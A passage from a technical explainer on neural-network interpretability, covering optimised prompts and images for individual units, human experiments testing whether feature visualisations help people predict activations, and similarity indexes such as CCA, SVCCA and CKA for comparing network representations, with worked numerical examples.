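The best λ varies from feature to feature, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps eight prompts with values of λ from 0.1 to 10. The resulting prompts range from readable ones that activate the feature weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

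One unit in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Prompts produced by EPO showed that it also fires strongly for the misspelling "exmaple", and that the unnatural combination "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. A search through ordinary text would probably not find such prompts. However, the unit was mainly selective for these phrases at activations above 5. Many other prompts produced lower activations, and maximisation alone would have missed those prompts.

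The search also often gets stuck. Over 60 runs on that unit from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tackle this in *ADAPT* by choosing better starting points. Their method builds several groups of prompts by adding likely tokens and keeping the prompts with the highest activation, then improves them by replacing tokens. It keeps the groups separate so they don't all become versions of the same prompt. Cardoso and colleagues report that it consistently did better than EPO and two other search methods on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B.

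Each optimisation run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, 10,000 features would take more than nine days, whereas one pass through a large collection of text can find the examples that activate each feature most strongly. Optimisation is more practical for studying one direction, or for finding inputs that the collection doesn't contain.

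## Do the images tell people what a unit does?

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". For a unit that responds to boats, an optimised image should leave out the water that surrounds them in photographs. If so, people should learn something from optimised images that they can't learn from photographs. Researchers based mainly in Tübingen began testing this in 2020, and most of the results have been unfavourable to optimised images.

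### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of channels in GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it very little. The references were either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly, so guessing would score 50%.

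Ten people took part in the first experiment. A second, with 23 people, also tested simpler sets of references:

| Experiment | References shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One strong | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference images, people in the first experiment did little better than chance, so the synthetic images did help. But people who used them made more than twice as many mistakes as people who used photographs. They were also less confident and took about 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Results also didn't differ significantly between random channels and channels chosen because their images looked easy to interpret.

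The task favours photographs as explanations because participants are also tested on photographs. Participants can also succeed by knowing only what correlates with a unit's activation, not what causes it. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the boat unit detects water will still choose the right photograph if the boat is on water. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting activations, but the claim about causes remains untested.

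### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim with an intervention in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and hid part of each copy behind a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to boats and not to water should choose the copy in which the boat is still visible.

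They recruited 323 online workers and, after checking for carelessness, analysed 50 for each of five kinds of reference:

- With synthetic images, people were right 67% of the time.
- With photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, they were right 66% to 67% of the time.
- With no references at all, they were right 60% of the time.

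All four kinds of reference therefore helped a little, and about equally. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the workers. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer region.

This counts against the idea that synthetic images are especially good at showing causes, but the test was fairly coarse. The square covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so it is often too large to separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face. For most units, people scored close to chance or just above it whichever references they had, so a difference between the kinds of reference would have been hard to detect. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the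 activation.

### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, for example because they have more units and so less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by giving the original task to more than 1,900 online workers. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images.

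People were right about 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. Networks with more parameters or more training data did no better, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both, and they tended to help less for more accurate networks. They helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which fits the idea that sensitivity to tiny changes spoils the images. But even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than synthetic images.

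These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph is among those in ImageNet that activate the unit most and the other is among those that activate it least. In a slightly harder version, the stronger photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 1% of photographs activated the unit more. Accuracy with synthetic images then fell almost to chance for both networks tested, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People had evidently learned something about the unit's most extreme activations but much less about the rest of its behaviour.

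*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a flaw in the task with a control experiment. The experiment replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could do this by elimination, because if all these references show corn, the photograph without corn is probably the answer.

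The difference between the two baselines matters because the scores of different networks are close. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its own baseline. Small differences between networks on this task therefore mean little. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is harder to explain by a difference in baselines, since Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed a single strong reference and no weak ones.

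Colin and colleagues later designed two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features are sparse autoencoder entries instead of single units, and participants see a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature is active in each.

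A click scores 50 if it lands on a point with average activation for that photograph, and 100 if it lands on the highest. In between, the score depends on rank. If the average is higher than 70% of the pixels and the clicked point is higher than 85%, the click is halfway from average to best and scores 75. The main results, from 377 participants, were:

| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
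| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, trained without class labels for use in many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, the network of the same size trained with labels, so the newer networks were again no easier to interpret. Features that were active in a small area tended to be easier to understand. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least, so confidence is poor evidence that someone has understood a feature. Because participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, we can't tell from the study how much the synthetic images contributed.

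Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000, and released their data to help others develop automatic tests. Colin and colleagues describe a later automatic test that replaces the participants with a measure of how similar two images look. Its scores correlate with the human results. Most of the differences it finds between networks come from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

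### Does the network process the images like photographs?

Synthetic images may help so little because they activate a unit through different earlier units than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a sanity check for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used GoogLeNet's output units, since each is trained to respond to a known class. If an image made for the "cat" unit shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

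For each layer, they computed the average correlation between the activations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. They then put the result on a common scale:

```
similarity = (synthetic − different) / (same − different)
```

Suppose the correlation in some layer is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and a synthetic cat. The similarity score is then (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the synthetic cat is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and a score of 0 would mean that it is only as similar as an airplane photograph is.

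The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. The low scores therefore extended into layers that are supposed to respond to more complex patterns. Differences in the early layers alone might not matter much, because a synthetic cat can have unusual colours and edges and still have the right ears. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

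They also checked whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly as the synthetic ones, and it didn't seem so. Through most of the network, photographs from a collection with none of ImageNet's classes were still much more similar to others of their own class than synthetic images were to photographs.

The conclusion may be a little too strong. The correlation compares the values in a layer position by position, so a synthetic image with the right features in unusual places could score low. Photographs of the same class often have a similar layout, which would raise the standard for synthetic images. The check also covered only ten classes and the 2017 method. VITAL might do better, because it matches activations in several layers to those of real photographs.

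Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can modify it to produce misleading visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. This is a problem for anyone using the images to audit somebody else's network.

### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Even a perfect optimiser finds only the input with the highest activation, and perhaps the one with the lowest. Two units can agree on both and behave very differently in between. Let x be how closely an image matches some pattern, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one, and consider these two units:

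```
A(x) = x⁴
B(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁴
```

| Match x | Unit A | Unit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two units, A and B, could both respond most to a perfect match with the same pattern and least to no match. Feature visualisation would then produce the same images for both, even if unit A barely responds until the match is nearly perfect and unit B responds strongly to a vague resemblance. If the pattern is a boat, you can't tell from the images whether the unit will also fire for a bathtub.

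Geirhos and colleagues generalised this. If you know a function's highest and lowest values and an input that gives each, you can always guess the value halfway between them and never be wrong by more than half the range. They proved that no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any function, there is another with the same maximum and minimum for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input. Their proof uses a more extreme version of units A and B, in which one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum when x is 0.5.

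It doesn't help to know that the function always rises with x, as the two units show, or that it consists of straight pieces, as it does in a network with max(0, z) units. You can't even be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum unless you know that the function changes slowly enough. If the function is a straight line with a single input, you can predict activations exactly, because two points determine the line. Two points generally aren't enough for a linear function of several inputs.

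This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82% that people scored with synthetic images. People may guess correctly about the units that training usually produces, and the proof shows only that other units exist for which the same guesses would be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues say that nobody knows how common such units are in trained networks. The harder version of the 2023 task suggests that the problem matters in practice, since predictions from synthetic images became almost useless just below the top 1% of activations.

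The same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two units can share their top ten photographs and differ on the eleventh.

If units are hard to interpret because they can behave in complicated ways between their extremes, simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence for this in 84 GoogLeNet units. They started the optimisation from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction along the way. People in the 2023 study had scored higher on units whose gradient changed direction less over the first few steps (correlation −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on how far the whole optimisation strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with their scores.

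### Using the images to suggest hypotheses

Defenders of the method can point out that *Feature Visualization* presents it as something to combine with other tools, and says that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The article also checks optimised images against photographs, as with the dog-fur unit.

Showing people both kinds of image doesn't seem to be enough, since the mixture did no better than either kind alone in the 2021 experiment. But participants in these studies had to predict an activation from a fixed set of references. A researcher with access to the network can use the images to form a guess, then test it by running the network on new inputs. An image can then be useful even if it leads to the right guess only some of the time, as long as the tests can expose the wrong ones. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend the images for exploring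 a network but not for confirming what a unit does.

An optimised image for the boat unit that shows a hull and no water would suggest that the unit responds to the boat. The researcher could then compare its activations on photographs of boats on water, boats in car parks and empty sea. Photographs that activate the unit more weakly would show whether it behaves more like unit A or unit B. If the unit passes these tests, ablation can show whether the network relies on it to recognise boats.

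Optimisation is most useful here when it finds an input that the dataset doesn't contain, such as the misspelling "exmaple", which activates one language-model unit. Ordinary examples are unlikely to suggest that the unit responds to this misspelling, but a single run of the network is enough to check it.

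## How can the representations of two networks be compared?

Comparing two networks by matching units with the same index fails because unit 7 of one network need not correspond to unit 7 of the other. Different random starting weights generally lead to different units, even with the same architecture and training data. Networks with different architectures may not have the same number of units per layer.

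One way to compare two networks is to run the same inputs through both and pair the units whose activations correlate most strongly. This works poorly if one network uses a single unit for something that the other spreads over several. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 attempt to find groups of units in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations as weighted sums. In the intermediate layers, the largest such groups were very small.

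Most researchers use a similarity index, which compares two representations as wholes. It takes the activation matrices of two layers and gives a single number. Both matrices must be computed from the same inputs, but the layers can usually have different numbers of units.

Here is an invented example with four pictures and two units in each layer. Each unit's average has been subtracted from its activations, as most indexes require.

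| Picture | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black dog | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| White dog | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Black car | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| White car | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The columns of X are 3u and v, and the columns of Y are u and 3v, where u = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and v = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. In both layers, the first unit separates dogs from cars and the second separates black from white. But in X the difference between dogs and cars is three times as large as the difference between black and white, and in Y it is a third as large. Whether the two representations count as the same depends on which differences the index ignores.

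### What an index should ignore

An index is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation leaves the score the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the main kinds that researchers consider:

| Change | What it does | Effect on the inputs' positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | Puts the units in a different order | Keeps all distances and angles |
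| Orthogonal transformation | Rotates or reflects activation space | Keeps all distances and angles |
| Isotropic scaling | Multiplies every activation by the same positive number | Keeps angles and multiplies all distances equally |
| Invertible linear map | Replaces the units with weighted sums of them, without losing information | Can change both distances and angles |

A permutation is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, and the first three are all special cases of an invertible linear map. Adding a constant to a unit's activations is a separate kind of change, and subtracting each unit's average activation removes it.

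Almost everyone agrees that an index should ignore permutations, since the order of the units is arbitrary. The main dispute is whether it should also ignore invertible linear maps, such as the one that turns X into Y by dividing the first unit by 3 and multiplying the second by 3. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted an index that ignores these maps, because the next layer can undo them, just as it can undo a rotation.

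However, the distances between the pictures differ. The picture nearest to the black dog is the white dog in X and the black car in Y. An index that is unchanged by any invertible linear map can't detect this difference.

An index that is unchanged by rotations, reflections and the rescaling of individual units is also unchanged by every other invertible linear map. This is because any such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

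Rotations can also matter when a representation's axes have meanings. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations with an axis that runs from "bright" to "dark". In Bau and colleagues' experiment, rotating AlexNet's conv5 layer removed 80% of its unique detectors, but an index that ignores rotations would give the original and rotated layers a perfect similarity score. Such an index can show that two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, but not that their units are equally easy to interpret.

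### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the neuroscience method from the first section, compares two networks without matching their units. It makes a table for each network of the differences between its responses to pairs of inputs, then compares the two tables. Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured the difference between two responses as one minus their correlation, and compared the tables using Spearman correlation. Researchers can choose other measures for either step, and the choice affects which changes to the representations the index ignores.

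The four pictures form six pairs. With ordinary distances, the tables contain:

| Pairs | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same object, different colour (two pairs) | 1 | 3 |
| Same colour, different object (two pairs) | 3 | 1 |
| Different object and colour (two pairs) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.5. The layers agree about which pictures are furthest apart but disagree about which are closest.

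Researchers have used the method to compare very different kinds of data. The review *Representational maps in the brain* describes a comparison of brain scans from people with single-cell recordings from monkeys, taken while both viewed pictures of animate and inanimate objects. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compares brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp and layers of a convolutional network, using 24 objects, which form 276 pairs.

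### Comparing the spaces that units span

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the opposite approach to distances and ignores them altogether. It looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

```
ρ1 = largest possible correlation between X a and Y b
```

where a and b are lists of weights, one per unit. CCA then finds a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the sum already found in its own layer, and continues until it has as many pairs as the smaller layer has units. The score is usually the mean of the correlations ρ1, ρ2 and so on, or the mean of their squares.

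For the four pictures, CCA can pair the two object units with each other and then the two colour units. Both correlations are 1, so the score is 1. The scale of the activations doesn't affect the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Raghu and colleagues describe the same calculation geometrically. A unit is a vector with one number per input, and a layer is the space that its units' vectors span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. CCA compares the spaces of two layers. X and Y span the same space, which contains every weighted sum of u and v.

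CCA gives every direction in this space equal importance, including those that carry only noise. Raghu and colleagues give an example with three layers. A has 50 dimensions, B has the same 50 plus 150 dimensions of noise, and C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful dimensions. CCA finds the same 50 correlations of 1 when comparing A with B as when comparing A with C, even though A captures everything useful in B but misses most of what is useful in C.

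Their solution, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first reduces each layer to the directions along which its activations vary most, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. They used it to compare two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Restricting a 512-unit layer to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer. Keeping 25 units chosen at random, or the 25 with the highest activations, gave much lower accuracy. They also compared layers at different times during training and found that layers near the input generally reached their final form first.

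The cut-off can determine the score. In X, the object unit accounts for 90% of the variance (9 out of 9 + 1), and the colour unit does the same in Y. With a cut-off of 99%, SVCCA keeps both directions in each layer and gives a score of 1. With a cut-off of 90%, it keeps only the object direction in X and only the colour direction in Y. These directions are uncorrelated, so the score is 0.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with a weighted average. They had noticed that many of the correlations between a layer and its final version kept changing after the network's performance had stopped improving, which suggested that some directions were unnecessary. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the layer's activations:

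```
weight_i = sum over units j of |h_i · x_j|
PWCCA = (sum of weight_i × ρ_i) / (sum of weight_i)
```

Here h_i is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in X, scaled to length one, and x_j is the column for unit j. If two correlations are 0.9 and 0.1, their plain mean is 0.5, but weights of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.7. PWCCA still gives X and Y a score of 1, because any weighted average of two 1s is 1. Its weights come from only one layer, so swapping the layers can change the score.

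### When there are more units than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity index that is unchanged by every invertible linear map isn't useful for very wide layers. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such an index gives the same score to every representation of full rank, meaning one in which no input's row of activations is a weighted sum of the other rows.

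Suppose X and Y are two such representations of n inputs by p units, with p at least n, and Z is a third representation to compare them with. The proof has three steps:

1. Add p − n suitable rows to X and to Y to make two square, invertible matrices, X′ and Y′.
2. Let A be the inverse of X′ multiplied by Y′. Then A is invertible and XA = Y.
3. An index s that ignores invertible linear maps gives s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

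So a trained layer and an untrained one would be equally similar to Z. With four inputs, each unit's activations form a vector of four numbers, and any four linearly independent units span the whole space of such vectors, whatever the layer has learned.

This matters in practice because convolutional layers can be very wide. If each activation in AlexNet's fifth layer counts as a unit, the index needs more than 43,264 photographs to distinguish anything. Some layers have more units than the network's training set has examples.

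Comparing the same layer in two copies of a network can require fewer images. Raghu and colleagues treat each position in the image as a separate input and each channel as one unit, so two photographs provide 338 inputs for AlexNet's 256 channels. They do not recommend this for comparing different layers, whose positions don't correspond.

Kornblith and colleagues' second objection, which applies even when there are plenty of inputs, is that an index that ignores the scale of different directions discards useful information. Training is sensitive to this scale. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching one direction changes what the model learns first, while rotating the inputs doesn't change the course of learning. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to have similar high-variance directions, and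 so similar distances between inputs.

They therefore wanted an index that is invariant to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling but not to other linear maps. Raghu and colleagues are right that the next layer can compensate for any invertible linear map. The two groups disagree about whether layers should count as similar when they make the same information available to the next layer, or only when they also give it the same prominence.

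### Centered kernel alignment

The index that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares pairs of inputs, as RSA does. It measures how similar two inputs are by the dot product of their rows, which is large and positive if their activations are large and point in similar directions. For the black dog, the dot products with each picture are:

| Picture | In X | In Y |
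| --- | --- | --- |
| Black dog | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| White dog | 2 | −2 |
| Black car | −2 | 2 |
| White car | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Let K be the full four-by-four table for X, and L the table for Y. If the tables agree, multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives a large total. The rows above contribute 6.25 − 4 − 4 + 6.25 = 4.5, and by symmetry the rows for each of the other three pictures contribute the same, so the total is 18.

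Comparing units instead of inputs gives the same number. The dot product of each unit's column in X with each unit's column in Y is squared, and the squares are added up. The two object units give 3u · u = 3, the two colour units give v · 3v = 3, and each pair of an object unit and a colour unit gives 0, so the total is 9 + 9 = 18. The totals from inputs and from units are always equal when the similarity between inputs is a dot product. An index can therefore compare all pairs of units without first matching units between the networks.

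Dividing the total by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. In general form,

```
HSIC(K, L) = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²
CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))
```

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. The second line makes the index ignore isotropic scaling, since doubling every activation in X would otherwise quadruple HSIC. For dot products and columns with their averages already subtracted, this simplifies to linear CKA:

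```
linear CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|)
```

Here |M| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so |XᵀX| is √82, and |YᵀY| is the same. Linear CKA is therefore 18/82, or about 0.22.

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity between two inputs, and CKA works with others besides the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how much the index emphasises small distances. They found little difference between the RBF kernel and the dot product in most experiments. Statisticians have known the formula for linear CKA as the RV coefficient since 1976.

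### CKA as a weighted version of CCA

The difference between 1 and 0.22 comes from how the indexes weight each direction. Let p_i be the principal components of X, the uncorrelated directions into which its variation across inputs divides, each with length one. Let λ_i be the amount of variance along each. Let q_j and μ_j be the same for Y. If X has no more units than Y, then

```
CCA (mean squared) = sum over i, j of (p_i · q_j)² / (number of units in X)

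linear CKA = sum over i, j of λ_i μ_j (p_i · q_j)² / (√(sum of λ_i²) × √(sum of μ_j²))
```

CCA and CKA both add up the overlaps between components, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two components. For the four pictures, the components are u and v in both layers, with variances of 9 and 1 in X and 1 and 9 in Y. CCA gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. CKA gives (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/82, or about 0.22, which is lower because each layer's main component is the other's minor one.

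Linear regression measures how well weighted sums of Y's units predict X's units, and it uses only the variance in X. It gives a score of 1 here because Y's units predict X's perfectly.

Another method, orthogonal Procrustes, rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. It uses the singular values of YᵀX, which measure how strongly the two layers vary together along different directions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that Procrustes adds these values while CKA adds their squares, and proves that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees a close fit by Procrustes and by a common form of regression. A close fit by regression doesn't guarantee a linear CKA close to 1, as the example shows. The Procrustes score in the example is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

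| Index | Score for X and Y |
| --- | --- |
| CCA, PWCCA and linear regression | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of the variance | 0 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.60 |
| RSA with ordinary distances | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 |

All of these scores are valid, but they measure slightly different things, so a score means little without the name of the index and its settings. RSA and CKA are more similar than the table suggests. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the main difference as RSA's use of distances and CKA's use of dot products. The two become equivalent with suitable centring, according to a 2024 result cited in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025).

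### Finding the matching layer

The correct similarity score for two real networks isn't known, so Kornblith and colleagues devised a test in which the right answer seems clear. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They left out the final layer of class scores, so guessing would be right about one time in ten.

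| Index | Correct layer found |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

PWCCA did about as well as guessing, and none of the cut-offs tried for SVCCA revealed the order of the layers. Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the final division, and adding that division raised accuracy from 22.2% to 99.3%. CKA with an RBF kernel did as well as linear CKA, except that accuracy fell to 80.6% when σ was a fifth of the median distance between inputs.

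The results were much closer on Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten of them to translate English into German, and compared the 12 sublayers of the part that reads the English text. A sublayer performs four operations in turn, and they ran the test on the activations after each one:

| Index | Normalisation | Scaling | Attention or feed-forward | Residual addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
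| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| CKA, RBF kernel (σ = 0.4 × median) | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

Linear CKA did worse than both versions of CCA at three of the four points. One likely reason is that the comparison used 75,804 tokens, probably far more than the number of units in a sublayer, so the theorem about wide layers wouldn't apply. All the sublayers also have the same width, which removes another possible source of error for CCA.

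The scaling operation in the Transformers multiplies each unit by its own constant. After that operation, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern that CCA and the other indexes missed, with attention sublayers resembling one another more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers, and vice versa. CCA ignores this kind of scaling, so its scores are identical before and after the operation.

The test is limited as a way to choose an index because it assumes that networks trained from different starts do similar things at the same depth. It also checks only which layer scores highest, so an index could pass even if all its scores were too high. Later tests used other criteria, such as whether an index gives higher scores to networks from the same family. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, RSA and linear CKA separated families about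 equally well, and CCA separated them poorly. But Klabunde and colleagues compiled rankings from many such tests, including *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of 24 measures, and concluded that "no measure generally stands out".

### Depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to study what happens when a network has too many layers. They started with a 10-layer convolutional network and repeated its layers two, four or eight times:

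| Layers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 93.9% |
| 18 | 94.8% |
| 34 | 93.7% |
| 66 | 91.3% |

In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, which suggests that these layers contributed little. To check this without CKA, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks but stopped rising less than halfway through the 66-layer one. This result makes the finding convincing because it doesn't depend on the choice of similarity index.

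ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, did not have this problem. Their layers formed a grid pattern in which the activations after each addition resembled one another but not the activations inside the blocks. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of different depths, the extra layers of a deeper network seemed to fit between the layers of a shallower one rather than after them.

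Wider networks learned more similar representations. As the number of channels grew, CKA between networks trained from different random starts approached 1, at smaller widths for early layers than for late ones. Morcos and colleagues had already found the same trend with PWCCA, using a random sample of 128 channels from each network so that the number of units couldn't explain it. They also reported a correlation of −0.96 between the distance between networks and their accuracy on test images. These networks differed in width, and greater width may have increased both similarity and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity is a good guide to accuracy among networks of one size.

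Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10's real labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on real labels were more similar to each other than those trained on shuffled labels were. Two networks that had memorised the same shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than either was to a network trained on real labels.

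Early layers also seem to depend less on the dataset than later layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later layers weren't. Untrained networks were much less similar to either group, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the resemblance.

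A high CKA between two classifiers could mean only that both separate the classes, such as dogs from cars. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA within each CIFAR-10 class and averaged the results. The averages were similar to the scores for all images together, so the networks also represented differences between images of the same class in similar ways.

However, the agreement was mostly confined to a few directions. Kornblith and colleagues took the principal components of one network's representation and checked how strongly a second network's representation varied along each. The networks matched on the components with the most variance but not on the rest. In the 64-unit layer just before the class scores, they shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. CKA can still be high because it gives little weight to the other directions.

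## How far can a similarity score be trusted?

In their layer-matching test, Kornblith and colleagues checked only whether CKA was higher for the right pair of layers than for the wrong ones, which doesn't show what any particular score means. Two layers of random numbers, for example, can have a linear CKA of 0.5.

### Similarity by chance

Suppose that X and Y each hold the activations of d units on n inputs, and that every activation is an independent random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two representations have nothing in common, so a score of 0 would be ideal. Linear CKA is |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|), and for normally distributed numbers its parts have these average sizes:

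1. Subtracting a unit's average leaves n − 1 independent values. Call this number m.
2. Each entry of YᵀX adds up products of unrelated numbers, so its average is 0, but its square averages m. With d² entries, |YᵀX|² averages d²m.
3. XᵀX has d diagonal entries, which multiply each unit by itself, and their squares average m² + 2m. The squares of the other d(d − 1) entries average m.
4. |XᵀX|² therefore averages d(m² + 2m) + d(d − 1)m, which simplifies to dm(n + d). |YᵀY|² has the same average.

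Dividing these averages gives

```
chance CKA ≈ d²m / (dm(n + d)) = d / (n + d)
```

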